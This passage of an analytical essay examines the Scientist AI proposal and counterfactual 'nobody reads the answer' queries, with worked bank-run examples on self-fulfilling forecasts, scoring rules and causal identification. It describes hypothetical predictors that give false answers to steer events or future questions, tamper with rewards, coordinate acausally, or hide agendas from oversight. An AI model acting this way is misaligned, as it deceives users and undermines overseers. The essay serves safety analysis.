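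Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on symmetry. They consider every way of rearranging possible worlds, written σ, that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in a fair coin toss next year is a simple case. For a predictor Q, σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged version of it. An objective J is consequence-invariant if

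J(σQ) = J(Q) for every σ,

and a training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′. The posterior has the matching property that σP_n = P_n, because the rearrangements change neither the prior nor the dataset.

In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and publishing a higher probability of a step to the right makes that step more likely. Every future has an equally probable mirror image. If a predictor is itself invariant, any pull it exerts towards +5 on one side must have a matching pull towards −5 on the other, so the symmetry prevents it from steering the marker to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

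The definition therefore protects against only some goals, depending on which symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues say that it would be hard to certify from a predictor's behaviour that it meets the definition, and that the definition's exact relation to the requirement in words is still an open question. The requirement in words is easier to audit, because an inspector could read the training code and ask how the developers chose the final checkpoint.

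### What past data leave open

Hudson and Treutlein pointed out that training a predictor only on data from before its forecasts had any influence does not determine which world it will forecast once people start reading its answers. In the bank example, the predictor could have learned any of three rules.

| What the predictor has learned to forecast | Forecast for a past case | Forecast once people read its answers |
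|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody reads its answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| What happens if people read a simpler predictor's forecast of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.122 |
| What happens if people read its own answer | 0.10 | 0.146, 0.5 or 0.854 |

More data from the same period would not help. All three rules assign the same probability to every past outcome, so new observations don't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. The choice then depends on the prior, or on which rule the training procedure finds first.

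Random erasure can separate the rules because the predictor answers in a world where people normally read its forecasts, but its score comes from cases where they did not. An answer of 0.854 would soon look wrong, since only about one in ten of the banks in those cases fails. An answer of 0.146 is harder to tell apart from the true rate of 0.10. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 170 erased forecasts, which at an erasure rate of 1 percent means 17,000 questions about similar banks.

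In the Scientist AI papers, the person asking chooses which world the question is about. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires the predictor to assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. Depositors reacted to newspaper reports long before there were AI predictors, so such a predictor could infer that they will react to its forecasts too. If the regulator asks only whether the bank will fail, the predictor should take those reactions into account. To get the answer 0.10, she has to state that nobody will read the forecast.

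Her question is then unambiguous if the predictor has learned to interpret that statement as she means it. Past data include many banks with no AI forecast, but none with a forecast that nobody read, so the predictor has to treat the two situations as alike. The Scientist AI's training also includes questions of the form "what would happen if you were to output q?", and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these is still an open problem.

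Each new training run will include more cases in which people read a forecast. If the records omit what the newspaper published, the predictor may mistake failures caused by its own forecasts for ordinary ones. Company 20's forecast would rise in this way from 6 to 7.8 and then to 8.88 over successive runs, even though each run used a fixed dataset. Developers therefore need to record which forecasts people saw. They could also erase a few forecasts at random before anyone reads them and add the outcomes to the next dataset, so that it includes cases in which nobody saw the forecast.

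## The sandboxing argument, step by step

Bengio and colleagues put the case for their virtual sandbox into one sentence of the 2025 proposal. If the question assumes that the output has no influence, they write, the AI cannot shape real events, and the assumption also rules out self-fulfilling prophecies, reward tampering and manipulation of the AI's code. Reward tampering means gaining control of the mechanism that computes one's own score. The sentence relies on several premises that it does not state. Written out, the argument is:

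1. The predictor can affect the world only through its answers.
2. It chooses each answer for its score on the present question, without regard to later ones.
3. It aims at nothing except accuracy.
4. The question assumes that the answer has no effect, and an answer counts as accurate if it matches what would happen under that assumption.
5. Under that assumption, the question has exactly one correct answer.

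Conclusion: the predictor has nothing to gain by choosing an answer for its effects, and its best answer is the correct one.

This conclusion is weaker than the proposal's wording suggests. People in the real world may still read the answer and react to it. The argument shows only that the predictor did not choose the answer because of how they would react.

### What a predictor can gain from influence

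A predictor whose score depends on real outcomes can do better if the world becomes easier to predict. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control. The same incentive exists on a much smaller scale in a single forecast about one bank.

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts as long as the forecasts cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that can. In their model, the forecaster knows how the probability of the event, f(p), responds to the published forecast p, and picks the p with the highest expected score. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once it is published, so honest forecasts and self-consistent forecasts are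 the same.

They proved that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees such forecasts. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a case where that forecast is the only self-consistent one but a different forecast scores better. This holds even when people react so mildly that a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the outcome.

Squared error shows why. The expected error of a published forecast p is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². At the best forecast between 0 and 1 the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

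p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only if p is exactly 0.5 or if small changes in the forecast have no effect on the outcome. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes gets the best score.

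Take the calmer depositors from the earlier example, for whom about 0.126 was the only self-consistent forecast. The forecast with the smallest expected error is about 0.04, although the bank then fails with probability 0.103. Understating the danger keeps depositors calm, and a bank that will very likely survive is easier to forecast. With the more nervous depositors of the original example, exaggeration pays in both directions:

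| Published forecast | Probability of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.125 |
| 0.968 | 0.898 | 0.097 |

The forecasts 0.032 and 0.968 tie for the best score, and neither is self-consistent. They tie because the formula is symmetric. Oesterheld and colleagues use a bank example with a less symmetric formula, where the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best forecast for their bank is that a run is certain, but publishing that forecast makes a run 94.6 percent likely.

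They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast. These are toy cases in which outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, so the averages are weak evidence about banks or elections, but they suggest that the effect is not rare.

When there are only two outcomes and developers know a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, they can choose a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to self-consistent as they like. However, such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. Suppose the outcome's probability never moves by more than the forecast does, and the developers tolerate an error of 0.01. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the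 same misreport near 1/2, so a system trained on it may forecast badly around 1/2. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree. The forecaster also still prefers either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A trained predictor may not act on this incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods lead to self-consistent forecasts instead, because they treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast. Which self-consistent forecast results depends on the starting point, as with the newspaper's repeated forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein add that reporting one's estimate is simpler than working out which report would score best, and that the two policies score the same on data the predictor could not influence. Training might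 therefore produce the simpler policy. In their example, a forecast of 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B is self-consistent, and so is one of 30 percent for A and 70 percent for B. A predictor that maximises its score picks the first, while one that reports its estimates could report either.

### How the assumption removes the gain

Under the no-effect assumption, f(p) is 0.10 for every p. Its slope is zero, so the formula above gives p = 0.10, and exaggerating only adds to the error.

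The same reasoning covers reward tampering and changes to the predictor's code, provided the predictor could cause them only through its answer. Suppose an answer includes an explanation that could persuade an engineer to install a scoring program that always gives full marks. In the imagined world nobody reads the explanation, so the old scoring program stays in place and the persuasive text doesn't raise the predictor's score.

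Bengio and colleagues also apply the idea to designing experiments. An AI that proposes experiments to learn as much as possible might gain by interfering with the source of the information. They suggest excluding such interference from the question and treating the AI's computations as outside the hypothetical world.

The argument does not cover a predictor that could alter the scoring program directly, without going through a reader. Physical or software isolation is needed to prevent that. Isolation works whatever the predictor aims at, as long as the barrier holds, but it has to leave an opening for the answers. A counterfactual query deals with that opening by changing which output is correct, without restricting what the predictor can output. It therefore constrains only a predictor that is trying to answer it. So the argument needs isolation to support its premise about channels, and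 something else to support its premises about the predictor's aims.

### A predictor that looks ahead to later questions

Hudson and Treutlein describe what could happen without myopia. A predictor that maximised its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer would benefit from a rapid stream of easy ones. A predictor that minimised its total error would benefit if people stopped asking, or asked only easy questions. Either could use its answers, including those about imaginary worlds, to bring this about.

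For example, the regulator asks about the bank on the assumption that nobody reads the answer. A reply of 0.90 instead of 0.10 adds 0.64 to the expected squared error on that question. But she does read the answer. Her next eight questions would have been about similar banks, each with an expected error of 0.09. If the alarming number makes her ask instead about matters the predictor can answer with certainty, the predictor avoids 0.72 of expected error. The false answer then lowers its total expected error by 0.08, even though the question was well designed.

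The timing of the score matters too. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a predictor that maximises the accuracy it expects when it answers from one that maximises the accuracy its answer turns out to have. The second would use any later opportunity to make its earlier forecasts come true. We cannot use past data to tell the two apart.

Hudson and Treutlein also describe a problem that remains even if the predictor is myopic. The same system answers many questions, so its choice on one is evidence about its choices on the others. A predictor that gives weight to such evidence (they call its decision theory acausal) might accept a slightly worse score now, reasoning that if it does, its other instances probably do the same and improve its situation in return. Hudson and Treutlein hope training will not produce this kind of reasoning, but they concede that a capable predictor of this type would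 behave normally in training.

Bengio and colleagues try to make long-term planning harder by removing memory. Every question goes to a fresh instance of the Scientist AI, and identical questions get identical answers. They argue that an agent typically keeps a lasting internal record of its goals and situation, which the Scientist AI would lack. A hidden agent could still try to work out its situation from clues in a question, which is one reason they advise leaving the AI itself out of the questions.

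A model without memory is not necessarily myopic. All its instances share the same learned parameters, so it could have a fixed tendency to exaggerate the risk in every question about banks without remembering any of them. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore treats the lack of memory as an additional safeguard against strategies that depend on memory, and bases its main argument on training.

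### Answering about one world while steering another

If a predictor has goals of its own, the no-effect assumption gives it no reason to abandon them. Someone who says who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman is talking about a fictional world, but may still choose the answer that will impress friends. Hudson and Treutlein use this comparison to separate two properties. One is the world that a predictor's answers describe. The other is whether the predictor takes account of what its answers do in the real world. They call a predictor that ignores those effects consequence-blind. The bank example shows how the two properties combine:

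| | Takes account of its real effects | Ignores its real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the real world | 0.032 or 0.968 for the best score, or any number that serves another goal | A self-consistent answer such as 0.146 or 0.854, depending on how the calculation runs |
| Forecasts a world where nobody reads the answer | 0.10 if it aims only at accuracy on this question, otherwise any number that serves its goal | 0.10 |

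In the top right case, the predictor's model of the world includes a system like itself and people who read that system's output, but does not identify the system as the predictor. To forecast what will happen to the bank, the predictor has to forecast the system's output, which requires forecasting what that system expects a similar system to output, and so on. It may end on a self-consistent answer that nobody selected for a purpose. Hudson and Treutlein find this worrying but probably less dangerous than deliberate selection.

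They conclude that asking about a hypothetical world makes a predictor safer exactly to the extent that it makes the predictor ignore the consequences of its answer. That seems slightly too strong. A predictor that knows its effects but cares only about accuracy on the present question would answer 0.10 to the hypothetical question and 0.032 or 0.968 to the real one, so the assumption helps even though the predictor knows that people will read its answer. They are right about a predictor with other goals. If it would benefit from the bank's failure, it can reply 0.854 to the hypothetical question and rely on the newspaper's publication of that figure to bring about the failure.

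Hudson and Treutlein add that such answers are hard to check, because nobody can observe a world that did not occur. Without something like random erasure, training may therefore push a predictor towards a version of that world that is easy to predict but wrong. They also doubt that a consequence-blind predictor would arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes one more likely.

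### The case that hidden goals will not arise

Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI inside the sandbox so that it probably never develops preferences, rather than use the sandbox to restrain a predictor with hostile goals. Earlier work on oracles, as they describe it in 2026, tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, agency depends on what a system is able to do, how strongly it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. They would limit the first two and make the system as intelligent as possible.

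Part of the argument concerns the prior probabilities that the Scientist AI gives to different theories of the world. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. If a theory that merely explains the data is extended with 10 bits of instructions for an agent with a hidden agenda, the longer version starts with a probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower. If both versions fit the data equally well, that ratio stays the same however much data arrive. Bengio and colleagues expect the longer version to fit worse, because computation used for a secret plan is not available for prediction. They also think an elaborate agenda would take far more than 10 bits.

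This argument has gaps, and its authors say the threat needs more research. The penalty applies to one theory at a time, but there are 1,024 different ways to add 10 bits. If all of them described agents, their combined weight would equal that of the theory without an agent. Presumably very few do, but the conclusion depends on how few. The penalty is also fixed, so a theory containing an agent that improved the predictions by a hundredth of a bit per observation would recover the 10 bits after 1,000 observations.

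The 2026 paper addresses the case where the data do favour such a theory. A posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one, just as a criminologist can describe a burglar. If a theory with a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find out by asking the predictor for its explanations. The theory would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent causes, making the system more likely to withhold its answers.

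But nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Developers would run a neural network that approximates it, and a process hidden in the network's parameters could pursue a goal even if the posterior gave that goal no weight. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses this possibility.

### The 2026 bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues start with a harm that the designers specify, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They count a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers through a guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. If the harm has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A threshold of 1, for example, would allow a probability of 0.010 to rise to about 0.027.

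They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. The bound has two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

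At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most

C_bad × R_shell.

Within any band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training produces a predictor in each band, so it has the same upper bound. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which excludes nothing.

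Bengio and colleagues explain why R_shell should be small by imagining the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. It might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 initially healthy users before they were seriously harmed. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

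The paper presents the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ as illustrative, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Independence is the least plausible part of the example, because one systematic mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce most of the 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million had that blind spot, the dangerous share would be around one in a million. An appendix acknowledges the general problem that dangerous predictors can stop being scarce if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

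In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the related claim that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This rarity alone is little reassurance, since accurate predictors are also exceedingly rare among random networks, and training finds them because the loss guides it there. The bound therefore compares predictors with similar loss. The risk depends on whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones for some reason other than loss.

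The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance, which means training gets no direct signal about the effects of answers. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident, for instance if they shared a feature that makes a network easier to train. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether gradients, remaining errors or other quantities available to the training algorithm can be used to predict which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

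Nobody can currently calculate either factor directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, presents it as a formal safety case. The formal part is sound but short, and nearly all of the safety depends on two numbers that have so far been argued for but not measured.

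Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result in the same paper. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe in the limit if a guarded system using the exact posterior would be safe. This result does not cover the imperfect predictors that come before the limit, which include any predictor people will actually use.

### What the bound leaves out

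The theorem supports the premise that the predictor has no goals of its own, and it does not depend on counterfactual queries. Bengio and colleagues limit it to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it does not cover a disaster that could follow from a single ordinary mistake. They also exclude misuse and harm from errors due to a lack of data or computation.

The theorem's probabilities of harm come from the posterior, not from the unknown truth, so a predictor can count as safe and still cause harm if the data contain too little information to recognise the hazard. The theorem also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset so that honest answers lead to harm.

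Bengio and colleagues leave agents built on the predictor and groups of interacting predictors to future work. They also accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it internally represents as true. The Scientist AI must express its reasoning as ordinary-language statements and assign each a probability, so that people can inspect it. This check could miss beliefs that the network cannot put into words. A hidden process that relied on such beliefs would have to keep its visible explanations coherent while distorting the answers that matter for safety, and Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound to make that improbable.

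## Why an internally consistent question is not enough

The sandboxing argument assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, an assumption that Bengio and colleagues call critical in their 2025 proposal. But they require only that a counterfactual query be internally consistent.

They qualify this by noting that an assumption can be internally consistent and still contradict the AI's training data, in which case any probability could appear valid. Suppose the data include a direct measurement showing that 40,000 people opened a newspaper's forecast last Monday. The regulator asks how many depositors would have withdrawn money on Tuesday if nobody had seen that forecast. Her question makes sense, but its assumption contradicts the measurement.

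### Dividing by zero

A conditional probability is a ratio. For an assumption x and an event y,

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If the data rule out x, they also rule out "x and y", so the ratio P(x and y) / P(x) becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The predictor's answer, q, has to satisfy P(x and y) = q × P(x), which is now 0 = q × 0. Every number satisfies this equation, including 0.10 and 0.854.

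Training does not settle the matter. Take an objective that averages squared error over all cases, each counted as often as it occurs. If y happens in a share r of the cases where x holds, the question contributes

P(x) × [r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²]

to the expected loss. When P(x) is zero, the contribution is zero whatever the predictor answers.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a stricter condition than internal consistency, under which the posterior has a unique answer whenever the prior gives a positive probability to the assumption and the dataset *together*. They also require a training objective that is lowest only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question it may receive. This is possible only if the permitted questions exclude those where the posterior is undefined, or if somebody has stipulated answers to them beforehand.

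Outright contradictions should be rare in their design, because it treats most text as a record that somebody made a claim. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. If an editor wrote that thousands of people read the forecast, the data show only that the editor wrote this. The editor may have been wrong, so the assumption that nobody read it keeps a small positive probability. Questions about the future are even less likely to lead to a contradiction, since no record can show that people read an answer the predictor has not yet given.

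The 2025 proposal compares the undefined case to the rule in classical logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a bank is solvent and also not solvent. Because it is solvent, the statement "the bank is solvent or it will fail tomorrow" is true. But the bank is not solvent, so the second half of the statement must be true, and the bank will fail tomorrow. The same steps prove that it will survive. The comparison is loose, because a contradiction implies both conclusions, whereas a predictor has to return a single number, and the mathematics does not determine which one.

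### Whether anything can use the freedom

Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process inside the predictor could exploit an undetermined answer by picking the number for its effects, with no loss of accuracy. Without such a process, the number depends on accidents, such as the network's initial parameters and how it generalises from similar questions, so the resulting error is arbitrary.

Arbitrary errors can do a great deal of harm. Suppose a predictor's answers to an undefined question about banks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a newspaper prints them. If depositors react as in the earlier example, about 500 banks in every thousand would fail, compared with 100 if the newspaper printed nothing. A process that aimed at failures would do more damage, since it could always answer 1 and bring down about 900. It could also pursue that aim through questions about other subjects,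 which arbitrary errors would not do. Testers might notice arbitrary answers more easily, because those answers would probably change when someone reworded the question.

Undefined questions also weaken part of the 2026 safety argument. In that argument, Bengio and colleagues claim that the constraints that make a predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. Where no answer is more accurate than another, deception carries no penalty. The network is still partly constrained, because the same parameters produce its answers to ordinary questions, where mistakes raise the loss. How much this restricts its answers to undefined questions is unknown.

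### Assumptions that are merely unlikely

The assumption that nobody reads an answer is usually possible but improbable. Suppose a predictor gives it a probability of 0.000001, and gives 0.0000002 to both nobody reading the answer and the bank failing. The conditional probability of failure is then 0.2. If the predictor overestimates the joint probability by 0.0000005, or one in two million, the conditional probability becomes 0.0000007/0.000001, or 0.7. The predictor then forecasts that the bank will probably fail, when without the error it would have forecast that the bank will probably survive.

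Dividing by P(x) multiplies any error in the joint probability by 1/P(x), which here is a million. The same error matters much less when the assumption is more likely:

| Probability of the assumption | Correct joint probability | Correct answer | Answer after an error of 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.20005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
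| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Developers can avoid this division by training a neural network to output the conditional probability directly, but the network then has very little to learn from. If the training cases are as varied as the world, the answer goes unread in only one case in a million. Answering 0.7 when the correct probability is 0.2 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in those cases but only 0.00000025 to the average over all cases, so a tiny improvement on the other cases would offset it. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 0.04 would take 100 unread cases, or about 100 million cases in all.

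The accuracy results in the 2026 paper do not rule out such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor epistemically cautious if it rarely reports near-certainty where the posterior assigns a lower probability, for instance by answering above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90. They show that if training brings the predictor's answers ever closer to the posterior, the share of these failures among the questions people ask approaches zero. But this result concerns an average over questions, and they note that after any finite amount of training, some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. Questions about unread forecasts would have more weight in the average if a regulator asked them every day, but the result offers little protection to someone who makes up a strange scenario once.

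More computation could help. The 2025 proposal includes training on synthetic examples, so developers could use the AI's own theories to generate many imaginary cases in which nobody reads the answer. This would bring the network closer to the theories, but the theories may be wrong about unread answers. Bengio and colleagues also suggest attaching confidence intervals to probabilities. If the joint probability in the example could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.0000007, the interval for the answer runs from 0 to 0.7, so the regulator would at least know not to rely on the answer.

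Hubinger and colleagues describe a problem that better arithmetic would not fix. A predictor may give a small probability s to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation whose operators control what it observes. If those operators would certainly make the assumption true, learning that it is true is evidence for the simulation, much as a rare random number was evidence of tampering. If s is one in a million, an assumption with an ordinary probability of 0.01 raises the probability of a simulation to about 0.0001. An assumption as unlikely as s raises it to 0.5, so half the weight in the answer comes from guesses about what the operators will do next.

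A predictor would avoid this if it assumed its data had a physical source and never considered a simulated one. Hubinger and colleagues do not know how to ensure that training produces such a predictor. They mention keeping a question's assumptions as likely as possible, which limits how far the question can depart from the real world.

### The price of rejecting questions

In the 2025 proposal, a guardrail rejects any question whose assumption is impossible. It can also reject assumptions whose probability is below a small threshold, especially if harm could result, or refer doubtful cases to people. Bengio and colleagues intend this partly as a defence against loopholes, since a capable AI given conflicting instructions might find a far-fetched interpretation that gets around a safety rule.

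They give no figure for the threshold, but we can choose one using the arithmetic above. If the joint probability may be wrong by e, and the user can tolerate an error of t in the answer, the assumption needs a probability of at least e/t. With e = 0.0000005 and t = 0.05, that is 0.00001. The threshold should be higher if the probability of the assumption is also uncertain, as it will be when the same predictor estimates both probabilities.

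Such a rule would exclude some of the questions people most need forecasts for. Regulators run stress tests to see how banks would cope with disasters that have never happened. Suppose a cyberattack on the payment system and the collapse of a large foreign bank each have a probability of 0.001 in a given week and are independent. The probability of both in the same week is 0.000001, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.00001 would block any question about what would happen next.

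Applied carelessly, the rule would also reject ordinary questions for being specific. Twenty independent facts, each true of half of all banks, together describe about one bank in a million. The guardrail should therefore look at the probability of the no-effect assumption given the rest of the question. If c stands for the description of the bank, the relevant ratio is

P(y | x, c) = P(x and y | c) / P(x | c).

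The description may be very unusual without making it any less likely that nobody reads the answer.

People can also make the assumption more likely to be true. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this by erasing answers at random, which gives the unread case a known, positive probability. Erasing one answer in a hundred would make that probability 0.01, which is 1,000 times the threshold of 0.00001.

No device can do the same for a world without powerful AI. A predictor whose data are full of powerful AI systems will assign that world an extremely low probability, unless the question is about a time before those systems existed. A guardrail that rejects improbable assumptions could therefore block the kind of question Hubinger and colleagues prefer.

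### Two coherent answers to one question

The predictor's answer can be wrong even if the assumption is reasonably likely and all of its probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a newspaper has published a failure forecast of 0.146 for every bank of a certain kind, and 14.6 percent of them have failed. Two causal models could explain this record. In one, depositors react to forecasts according to the earlier formula, and a bank without a published forecast fails with probability 0.10. In the other, depositors ignore newspapers, and a bank of this kind fails with probability 0.146 whether or not a forecast is published.

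More records of this kind will never favour one model over the other, and the same is true of the rules that a predictor might learn from past data. But for the unread world, one model gives 0.10 and the other gives 0.146.

The posterior averages over both models. If they began with equal weight, the answer is 0.123, which is correct under neither. If the model without reactions is 10 bits shorter to describe, its prior odds are 1,024 to 1 and the answer rounds to 0.146, regardless of how depositors actually behave. Each of these answers is unique, given the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken when the data are insufficient, and call it honest because it reflects what the prior and the data imply.

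Checking one answer against another would not expose the mistake. If 1 percent of forecasts go unread, the overall failure rate should equal 0.01 times the answer for unread forecasts plus 0.99 times the answer for published ones. This total is about 0.1455 in the model with reactions and 0.146 in the model without them. Either model passes the check if its overall failure rate matches its own total. Such checks can catch a predictor whose probabilities conflict, which makes them useful for measuring forecasters, but they cannot show which of two coherent models is true.

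Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider cases with features X, predictions Ŷ and outcomes Y, and ask whether records of all three reveal

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with features x if somebody sets its prediction to ŷ. Suppose the old predictions followed from the features by a fixed rule. Every case with features x then received the same prediction, and a model can ignore predictions altogether, credit their effect to the features, and still fit the records perfectly. Without further assumptions, no amount of data reveals the effect of the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this an important obstacle in practice.

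Random variation in the predictions can remove the obstacle, but only if it includes the output we are asking about. If the newspaper added noise to its forecasts, so that similar banks received 0.12 or 0.17, the records would show how depositors respond to slightly different numbers, but not what they do without a number. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require that any output whose effect we want to know had some chance of occurring in similar cases. To learn about the unread world, we therefore need the newspaper to have sometimes published nothing.

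They also found two ways to separate the effects without randomness. If the newspaper printed only "safe" or "at risk", they could compare banks just above and just below the cut-off, which are nearly alike except for the label. This would show how the effects of the two labels differ, but again not the effect of printing neither. The second way can be used when the forecasting rule is more complicated than the direct relationship it is based on. For example, if risk rises in a straight line with a bank's debt but the forecast follows a curve, any curve in the failure rates must come from the forecasts. This works only if the direct relationship is in fact straight.

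Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated reactions to predictions. They trained models on records produced under one predictor and tested them under another. Models that took the prediction as an input generalized to the new predictor when the records met one of the three conditions. When the records met none, including the prediction made the results worse than leaving it out.

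A Scientist AI could also learn from past reactions to rumours and newspaper reports, but these do not show how strongly people would react to a forecast from an AI they trust. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions can influence events and adding the results to the data. That seems a good way to teach a predictor that its answers have effects, though the size of a reaction in a toy situation may be a poor guide to the size of a bank run.

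### What an intervention takes for granted

Phrasing the assumption as an intervention, do(nobody reads the answer), works even if the assumption has probability zero, because it doesn't require dividing by that probability. In the 2026 paper, the released output can be a symbol meaning that the system released no prediction. A user could describe something close to a world where nobody reads the answer by setting the output to that symbol.

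Division by zero can still occur when someone estimates the answer from data. The earlier calculation for do(deletion) needed the failure rate in emergencies when nobody reads a forecast, which is an ordinary conditional probability. If people have always read the forecast in emergencies, estimating that rate means dividing zero failures by zero emergencies.

A causal model fills this gap because its equations produce a result for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occurred. For those combinations, the result depends on the form of the equations. The two models of the bank give 0.10 and 0.146 for do(unread). Neither calculation fails, so the user gets no warning that the data are insufficient to choose between the models.

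Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of the causal models under consideration is correct. This is fairly mild, because they allow any model that a computer program can express. Finding the correct model is harder. For that, they require that the data become, in the limit, as informative about the causal model as the observable variables allow. If nobody ever records what happens after an unread forecast, even unlimited data may rule out neither model of the bank.

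In a simple example from the paper, an object's mass in kilograms may determine its mass in pounds, or the other way round, and every measurement fits both models. The models differ when an intervention sets the mass in pounds to 10. If pounds determine kilograms, the mass in kilograms changes to match, but if kilograms determine pounds, it stays the same and the model describes an object with two incompatible masses. Conditioning on a mass of 10 pounds would instead give that combination a probability of zero.

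A badly drawn model of the bank could go wrong in the same way. If it had no arrow from reading the forecast to quoting it, do(nobody reads the answer) could produce a world in which journalists quote a forecast that nobody has seen. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles such constraints better, and have not yet made do(...) a formal part of the language for querying their predictor.

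### An answer that no outcome tests

Normally, a wrong model reveals itself when its forecasts fail. A counterfactual answer escapes this test once people have read it, because the outcome then comes from a world in which they read it. The record can even favour the wrong model. Suppose depositors do react, and the newspaper prints each model's answer for the unread world:

| | Model with reactions (correct) | Model without reactions (wrong) |
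|---|---|---|
| Answer for the unread world | 0.10 | 0.146 |
| Failures per 1,000 banks after publication | 122 | 146 |
| Apparent error | 0.022 too low | None |

The wrong model looks perfectly calibrated, while the correct one looks too optimistic, and after about 900 banks the gap would exceed two standard errors. Under consequence invariance, developers may not use this evidence to choose between the models. This prevents a mistake but does not give them a better test.

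Heitzig lists a closely related problem as an open question. Predicting how people would respond to different reports requires estimating their reactions to reports the predictor never made, but outcomes can be observed only for the report it did make. Once a bank's depositors have read the forecast, nobody can find out what would have happened to that same bank if they had not.

Erasure lets us test the answer on average. If the newspaper withholds 1,000 forecasts at random, about 100 of those banks will fail. The standard error of the failure rate is about 0.009, so an answer of 0.146 would be almost five standard errors too high. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the unread ones. In Holtman's design, erasures happen only in the planning model, so they produce no outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

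The withholding has to be random. A guardrail also withholds some answers, but perhaps mostly for banks that are already weak. A predictor that learned from those cases would overstate the danger to an ordinary bank, a bias like the one caused by deletions during emergencies.

Random withholding also needs many similar cases. Suppose a finance minister asks whether her country will have to abandon its fixed exchange rate this year if nobody reads the forecast. There may be no comparable countries to average over. If the device erases the answer, she has no forecast when she needs it and learns only one outcome. If the device does not erase it, she reads a forecast that assumes nobody reads it, so what happens to the currency will not show whether the forecast was right.

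## How other predictors and repeated questions restore the influence

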